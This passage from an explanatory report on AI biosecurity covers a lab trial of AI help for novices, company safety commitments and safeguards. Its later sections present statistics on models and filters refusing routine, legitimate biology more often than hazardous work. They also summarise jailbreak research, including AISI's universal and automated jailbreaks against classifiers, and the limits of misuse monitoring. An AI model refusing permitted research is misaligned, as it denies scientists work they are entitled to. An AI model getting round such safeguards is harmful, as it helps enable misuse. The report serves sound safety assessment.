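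A company designed or commissioned all of these tests to assess its own product. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encourages Anthropic to run more tests with people, develop new ones with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments.

### The Active Site trial

Participants in the studies described so far did no laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial in which they did, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety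 filters were off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a short course in using AI. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its main measure of success before the trial began, so that it could not choose a more flattering one afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and was consulted on its design, but Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over it.

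The trial used five harmless tasks that together stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's figures for the separate tasks look slightly better for AI.

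| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant, as 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But when researchers compare several tasks in more than one way, one comparison can easily look significant by chance.

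For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. The models seem to have helped people get started and get past early obstacles. That matters for risk because somebody who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, though the trial was too short to test this.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though they put the probability that it helped at least a little at 85.5%. They added this analysis because they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

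### Why few completions limit the result

Hong and colleagues planned their trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, by assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would complete them with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. About 6% of participants actually completed the tasks.

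With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The team calculated that if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Righetti, who helped lead the trial, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, since they had expected completion rates to more than double.

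The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could work only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for advice.

Many participants also made limited use of the models. Four in ten of those with AI access never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret pictures of experiments. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI access came to see AI as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

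### How often wrong choices caused the failures

Some readers took the result as proof that tacit knowledge protects society, while others blamed the models. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out which was right. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the DNA task because it begins with decisions that need no manual skill and that a good model should get right.

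Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as though 44 people had started correctly and then failed at the hands-on work.

The notebooks, however, show that many participants had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people worked with the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but chose the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, not 21%. Of the 48 people who tried and failed, 31 had made a choice that ruled out success however skilful they were.

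Some of the 31 may have misread or ignored a correct answer, although Rodriguez and colleagues found from the conversations that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. The recount covers only the group with AI. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, so the models' errors may explain why AI didn't help with this task, but not why novices without AI failed at it.

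According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. By a rough calculation, if these improvements had led all 60 people to make the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. The 32% is probably too high, for the same reason that the 41% is.

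Better advice would not prevent the failures at the bench, and completing one task is still far from completing all three. But the recount shows that wrong answers caused many of the failures, and AI developers are good at reducing wrong answers. This weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that nearly all the failures came from poor manual skill and better models would therefore change little.

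### The trials that are missing

A prediction about newer models needs testing on people, but no public laboratory trial appears to have done that with models from 2026. The other public laboratory studies of novices are tiny. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, about ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic-engineering exercise, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. Its results suggested a possible benefit from AI, but the pilot was far too small to establish one and was mainly useful for teaching the organisers how to run such a study.

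No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. This gap is serious because experts may be the first people AI helps to do something dangerous. In his METR post, Righetti expects such trials to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and it is harder to judge whether a new line of research has succeeded than whether someone has completed a known procedure. The trials would also need stricter oversight because they could themselves produce something harmful. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of how laboratory skills and tacit knowledge affect the risk.

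Laboratory trials are limited more by time than by money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large AI company, but it took four people more than a year. Righetti proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks in between. He adds that this schedule works only if a company can reverse its decision to release a model, which rules out open-weight models.

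The best laboratory evidence available to governments in December 2026 concerns models that are well over a year old. A government that insists on proof from a laboratory trial before it acts will always be judging the previous generation of models. Benchmarks provide more current evidence, but they don't measure what people can do with a model's help.

### A checklist for judging an uplift study

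*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating AI safety tests like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Six narrower questions cover most of what can go wrong in measuring uplift.

1. What did the comparison group have? It should have the internet but no AI, which is harder to arrange than it sounds now that search engines write AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search view without them, and Active Site blocked known AI tools on its devices and network. If everyone had AI, the study cannot measure uplift at all.

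2. Which models did people use, and when? Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Evidence that an old model helped people probably holds for its successors, but evidence that it didn't help may not.

3. Were the safeguards on or off? With them off, a study measures what the model is capable of. With them on, it measures what a user gets without defeating them. For an open-weight model the first measurement matters more, because users can remove the safeguards.

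4. Who took part? Results for undergraduates do not carry over to virologists, or the other way round. Experience with AI matters as well as experience with biology, and so does motivation, since paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone determined to do harm.

5. How close was the task to the real thing? Answering questions, writing a protocol and carrying it out are different achievements. A laboratory trial also leaves out whatever the organisers provide, such as equipment, materials and a legitimate reason to be there.

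6. How large an effect could the study have missed? "No significant difference" may mean that AI did nothing or that too few people took part. The confidence interval helps to tell these apart, and a reader should check whether its upper end would be large enough to worry about.

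## Checking whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

AI companies run most of the biological tests on their own models, and under self-regulation they also decide what to do about the results. Researchers have studied self-regulation closely in two older American industries, and it worked much better in nuclear power than in chemicals.

### Responsible Care and INPO

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. Nash notes in a chapter published by the US National Academies that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

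*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used data on toxic releases to compare the programme's members with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. At that time, members reported their own progress, and the association didn't expel those that fell behind. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

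Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces the difficulty of self-regulation to the harm that one company's failure often does to the whole industry. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it also creates three problems. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from being known as a member of a self-regulation program (adverse selection). After joining, it can neglect its commitments because outsiders can't tell it from the other members (moral hazard). A company that never joins still benefits if the industry's reputation improves (free riding).

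An industry representative defended the industry in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, the research had directly helped improve Responsible Care. Outside scrutiny can apparently fix a weak programme, though here it took more than a decade.

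The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams to inspect members' plants and rates what they find. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change. NRC records show that every company operating a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says INPO's oversight goes "well beyond" the NRC's.

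INPO doesn't publish its ratings, but the heads of the other utilities see them, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees regards the institute as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident anywhere would hurt them all. They had good reason to believe this. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) counts 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital. Ellis, who used to run INPO, also asks in the subtitle why nobody can replicate the industry's self-regulation.

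The two histories suggest four conditions that anyone can check in another industry.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see whether a company complies | Members reported on themselves | Inspectors visit, and other utilities see the ratings | Who sees the test results, and who can verify them |
| Breaches have a cost | No expulsions | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, the regulator | What a company loses by breaking a promise |
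| All the important companies take part | Many companies stayed out | Every operator belongs | Which capable developers have promised nothing |
| Companies suffer from each other's failures | Partly | Strongly | Whether one company's accident would hurt its rivals |

INPO also had the backing of federal licensing, which the table mostly leaves out. Each nuclear plant needs a federal licence, so a utility that ignored INPO still faced a regulator that could shut its plant. King likewise finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. INPO is therefore good evidence that self-regulation can add to a licensing system, but not much evidence about whether it can replace one.

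AI companies have some reason to worry about each other's safety failures, because a biological attack involving one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But they also compete for the same users and investors, and a company that delays a model for safety may lose them to a rival that doesn't. Nuclear utilities in INPO's early years mostly had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers.

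### How a safety framework turns a test result into a duty

In a safety framework, a company describes a capability that would worry it, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. It then chooses tests for that capability and specifies the safeguards a model must have if the tests are positive. Deciding this beforehand matters because test results usually arrive shortly before a planned release, when a delay is most disruptive.

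The wording of the trigger for safeguards matters too. If a company must add safeguards only after proving that a model is dangerous, it can release many models without them while the evidence is unclear. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards without waiting for that proof.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one of the company's trials, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a weapons-planning task as people with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the threshold in its framework. It decided that it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore applied the next level of protection, which included stronger measures against misuse for weapons and tighter security around the model's weights.

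OpenAI made a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as having "High" biological capability, and its framework requires safeguards before such a model is released.

These are the best examples of AI self-regulation working in biology. Two competing companies accepted extra costs, and accepted that they would wrongly refuse some requests from legitimate users, because of a risk neither had proved. However, both decisions rested on the companies' own judgement of ambiguous results. If either had judged its model safe enough to release without the extra protection, no outsider would have had the authority to overrule it. The decisions also don't show whether the safeguards stop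 misuse.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, jointly agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, and nine others joined later. They promised to test their models for dangers, including whether a model lowers the barriers to making biological weapons, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a record in a database of AI policies, notes that the administration also said it intended to pursue bipartisan legislation.

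Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 scored zero. That is a serious weakness for biosecurity, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

A company that scored zero may still have good security, because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons for not describing its defences in detail. But the scores show that outsiders cannot tell whether most of the companies kept the promise, so the programme fails the first condition even if some of them did keep it.

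At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the next round of commitments, which were closer to a safety framework. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories had apparently not published one.

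The commitments had some effect. Few companies had a safety framework before Seoul, but a year later most leading American companies had one. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called voluntary commitments a good first step because they are quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. That defence assumes that legislation will follow.

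### Ratings of the companies in 2026

The most detailed recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded them. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the three most relevant areas.

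| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) did not. This gap is more informative than the companies' exact grades, and by December 2025 the institute was describing it as growing. A company that publishes no biological testing may have done some privately, but outsiders cannot know the results or whether the company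 would have acted on them.

Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later the 2026 panel was still urging each of them to publish a full safety framework. Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open-weight models in 2026, which its grade may not reflect. The panel attributed what little credit the Chinese companies earned for safety frameworks largely to China's regulations rather than the companies' own efforts.

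Several of the lowest-scoring companies release open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the top four are American companies with closed models but relays a warning against reading too much into this. xAI, which is also American and has closed models, scored about as badly as DeepSeek.

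The grades have limits. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' official reports and must assume they are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The experts chose their own weights for the items within each area, so small differences in grades mean little. The institute is also a critic of the industry, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough".

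Secondhand accounts of the ratings need checking as well. Krishan reports that none of the nine companies runs trials measuring whether its models help people do harm, but Anthropic had published such trials with biologists in April 2026, and OpenAI had done so in 2024.

The index does not rate the university groups and small firms that build many biological AI tools, and the White House and Seoul commitments don't cover most of them either.

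### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, contained an unusually strong promise to pause, whatever its competitors did, if the company built a model that needed better safeguards than it could provide. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, told Krishan that the company will now consider such a pause only if its competitors do the same.

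To explain its new policy, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help, which had been slow to come. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk, and the index's panel credited it with commitments to third-party audits.

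The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company would do little to prevent a biological attack if an equally capable model were available elsewhere with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise. The promise was meant for a situation in which stopping would be expensive, and the company withdrew it before that situation arose.

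According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, as Anthropic did. One reviewer described a "moving goalpost", and the panel thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". His accusation goes beyond what the policies say, since they still require safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for instance, kept the biological protections it had introduced in 2025.

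In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that both proposals depend on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Neither company specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide that one was needed.

Tegmark and Anthropic largely agree about the cause. Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped in a race and that only binding standards for everyone can work. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the most burdensome safety promises are the least likely to survive without a rule that also binds competitors. That supports mandatory oversight, provided it covers the competitors that matter.

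### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

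1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design is better than that of the 2023 commitments because it doesn't rely only on companies' descriptions of themselves. It also resembles INPO in that the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

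The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

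The companies have made a clear promise to hire auditors by a deadline, so outsiders will soon be able to check whether they have done it. Learning whether the audits are any good will take longer, because that depends on how much the auditors see and who reads their findings. Nobody has announced an equivalent of INPO's system, in which the other utilities learn of a poor rating and the rating can raise insurance costs.

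The accord's other weakness is its membership. The six signatories include the three highest-rated companies in the index, which already did the most testing. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and all the Chinese developers have not signed. Among the rated companies, the accord could therefore make the most difference at xAI and Meta.

### What a failing commitment looks like

Companies rarely announce that they have broken a safety promise. Broken promises are more likely to show up as changes to the rules, gaps in reporting, or tests that don't cover the difficult question.

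In May 2025, about a week before applying its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, and the remaining requirements were still stricter than those already in force. But a company is not bound in the ordinary sense by a requirement it can change just before it takes effect. A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its own framework to reserve the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

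Some revisions are reasonable, since a framework that never changed would soon rely on outdated tests. A revision is suspicious when it weakens protections shortly before a model would have triggered them. Vague thresholds make this weakening harder to spot, because a company can reinterpret a threshold without rewriting it. The index's panel recommended that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds more measurable.

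**Late or missing reports.** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish its model card until August. By then, anyone who wanted to misuse either model already had access to it. A late report can still help researchers, but it can't inform the decision to release the model. In 2026, xAI also failed for the first time to answer the institute's survey.

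An AI company chooses which dangers to test a model for, how hard to probe it, what score counts as alarming and who sees the results. Anthropic, for example, set its own threshold for a notable result in its protocol-writing trial with biologists.

The timing of tests also matters. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before its staff use it widely. Even if a test finds a dangerous capability, the company may not act on it. The panel found no procedure at xAI that ties crossing a threshold to a release decision, and OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers.

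Companies can also drop a test from one model to the next. An outsider would notice only by comparing the two models' reports line by line, and would have to ask the company whether it dropped the test because it had become uninformative or because the result was unwelcome.

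## Checking whether company safeguards reduce misuse

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still fail to prevent misuse, because it usually promises only to apply safeguards, which may not work. Nobody can count the dangerous projects that failed because a model refused to help, though that would be the best measure of success. Researchers instead measure how often models refuse dangerous requests, how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and how often the safeguards block legitimate biologists.

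The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers technical safeguards and wider societal measures against severe biological misuse. Five technical safeguards matter most here: training models to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters, checks on users, monitoring backed by account bans, and leaving hazardous data out of training.

### Trained refusal

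Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining them. The model then has to recognise new requests of the same kind.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested how 52 models from ten developers respond to 542 prompts written by fifteen experts with doctorates. Of these prompts, 398 are high-risk, meaning they ask for information that a model should not give to the general public. The other 144 are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the high-risk prompts. Eight versions of Anthropic's Claude refused more than 90%, while OpenAI's larger GPT-5 models mostly refused between 65% and 80%. The best open-weight model refused 47.1%. For hosted models, these figures reflect both the model's trained refusals and the company's filters.

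Some companies have greatly improved their safeguards. Within one generation, Google's Gemini models went from refusing about one in ten high-risk prompts to refusing about half. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 64.6% for a new model, Beam, which ranked second among the 13 models compared. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts.

But refusal rates can also fall. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and scoring.

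| Model | High-risk prompts refused, May | High-risk prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Within weeks, the May results were no longer accurate for three of the four models. A single test before release would miss such changes.

The test also showed that the companies' safeguards share a gap. Most of the 52 models answered every high-risk prompt on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues withhold for safety reasons. The four most cautious models also did badly on it.

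The testers got these scores by asking directly, without trying to defeat the safeguards. They counted any substantive answer as a failure, even if it was incomplete or wrong, so a low refusal rate does not show that a model's answers would help anyone make a weapon.

One company's strict safeguards also do little to limit what other companies' models will answer. The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, and consulting several others raised the total only to 388. But an attacker would still care which model gives the best answers, and the most permissive models in the test were mostly older, smaller or open-weight.

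Trained refusal also leaves gaps in the newest models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without OpenAI's additional filters, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

### Automatic filters

An automatic filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks a user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever it rates as dangerous. It can catch dangerous exchanges that the model fails to refuse despite its training, and the company can change it without retraining the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement seems to have come from a change to its filters, since they produced none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July.

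Testers try to defeat filters with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because they work on many different harmful requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version did about as well in automated tests and increased refusals by only 0.38%.

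Anthropic's 2026 version is better still. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computing power of a simpler filter. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is a demanding definition of success, and someone planning real harm might not need all eight answers.

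The 0.05% is also a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. If, for example, one conversation in 100 concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those conversations, the filter would refuse 5% of them. A regulator would need the refusal rate for biology conversations alone.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested several companies' safeguards. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding jailbreaks was getting harder for some models. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart.

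In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes the time experts need to find a jailbreak a less reliable measure of safety, because an attacker who can automate the search needs less expert time. Companies can also automate their own searches. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also reproduces jailbreaks that others report, fixes them and retests the model.

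A filter that takes an expert weeks to defeat will probably stop most novices. It protects less once someone shares a working jailbreak, because other people can use the jailbreak until the company finds and fixes it. How quickly the company fixes jailbreaks therefore matters as much as how long they take to find.

AISI also found large differences between companies' safeguards. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's explanation that these differences usually come from how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. If so, companies with weak safeguards could improve them with existing methods, which is an argument for a compulsory minimum. That argument applies less to open-weight models, where AISI saw more limited progress.

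### Wrongful refusals of legitimate biology

In the BioTIER test, most models answered more than 98% of simple, harmless questions. The main exceptions were the models best at refusing dangerous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts but also nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were borderline, such as general questions about biological weapons, rather than questions about ordinary biology.

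*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly every AI agent set-up it tested refused legitimate biology work more often than dangerous work. It tested 16 set-ups, each combining a model with the software that lets it act as an agent, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

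The companies' filters issued most of these refusals before the model began to reason about the task. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react more to a request's general appearance than to its biological risk. Models that had room to reason sometimes recognised hazards that were otherwise missed, but too few requests got past the filters to show how much this helps.

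Some of the routine tasks were not perfectly safe, and a cautious company might reasonably refuse them. But the tasks came from research that scientific journals had accepted, so refusing them sets a stricter standard than peer review did. A refusal at one step can also keep an agent from finishing a long job.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) shows why a high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests. Since a third of the requests were benign, the model with the highest rate must have refused at least five in six of the benign ones.

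A better measure is how well a model distinguishes dual-use requests from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues used a score that is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use request and no benign one, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more benign requests and was no better at detecting dual-use ones.

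Companies disagree about how much wrongful refusals matter. xAI rates the risk of refusing routine biological work as equal to the risk of helping a malicious user, because refusals could slow the detection of an outbreak. A wrongful refusal usually delays a scientist or makes them switch to another model, whereas one successful attack could kill many people. But wrongful refusals are far more common, and nobody has measured their total harm to research.

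Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that companies can make a model refuse more high-risk prompts without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of high-risk prompts it refused rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points.

### Checking who the user is

Managed access can spare legitimate scientists many of these refusals, because approved users get a less restricted model while the public keeps the stricter version. Marshall and colleagues designed their prompts with this in mind. They would let verified researchers get answers to 149 of the 398 high-risk prompts, but would withhold answers to the other 249 from ordinary scientific users as well as the public.

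OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on checking users as the main safeguard. This should help biologists whose questions the public version refuses, but approving the wrong person could do more damage.

*A framework for managed access to biological AI tools*, from the American security nonprofit NTI, proposes matching the strictness of checks to each tool's risk. NTI interviewed more than 20 experts for the framework. It also seeks to keep access equitable, because a biologist at a small institution in a poor country may have a legitimate purpose but find it harder to prove.

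Published evidence is lacking on how often these checks stop malicious users. The checks should work best against people with no connection to a laboratory and worst against insiders with genuine credentials. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass both monitoring and verification.

AI may also weaken managed access, because the Frontier Model Forum expects models to become increasingly able to reproduce parts of a restricted biological tool from published papers and open-source software. AISI tested this in October 2026 by asking coding agents to re-create published tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, restricting access to a tool will offer little protection unless its developers also limit what they publish about it.

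### Monitoring, account bans and false alarms

A company can also look for misuse after it happens. Software searches conversations for signs of danger, staff investigate the most suspicious ones, and the company can close an account or contact the police. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists detection, monitoring and enforcement among the company's defences. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across many conversations that look harmless individually.

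Monitoring an AI agent has to cover more than text. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots because signs of misuse may be spread across the programs an agent runs, the data it opens and the order of its steps.

Monitoring can also flag far more harmless conversations than malicious ones, because hardly anyone who asks about biology is planning an attack. Suppose a company handles a million biology conversations, of which ten are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter would flag about 5,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten malicious ones.

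| Hypothetical case | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 5,000 | about 5,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 994,990 | about 994,990 |

The filter classifies 99.5% of conversations correctly, but only about one in 530 of the conversations it flags is malicious. Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is very rare, which is known as the base-rate problem.

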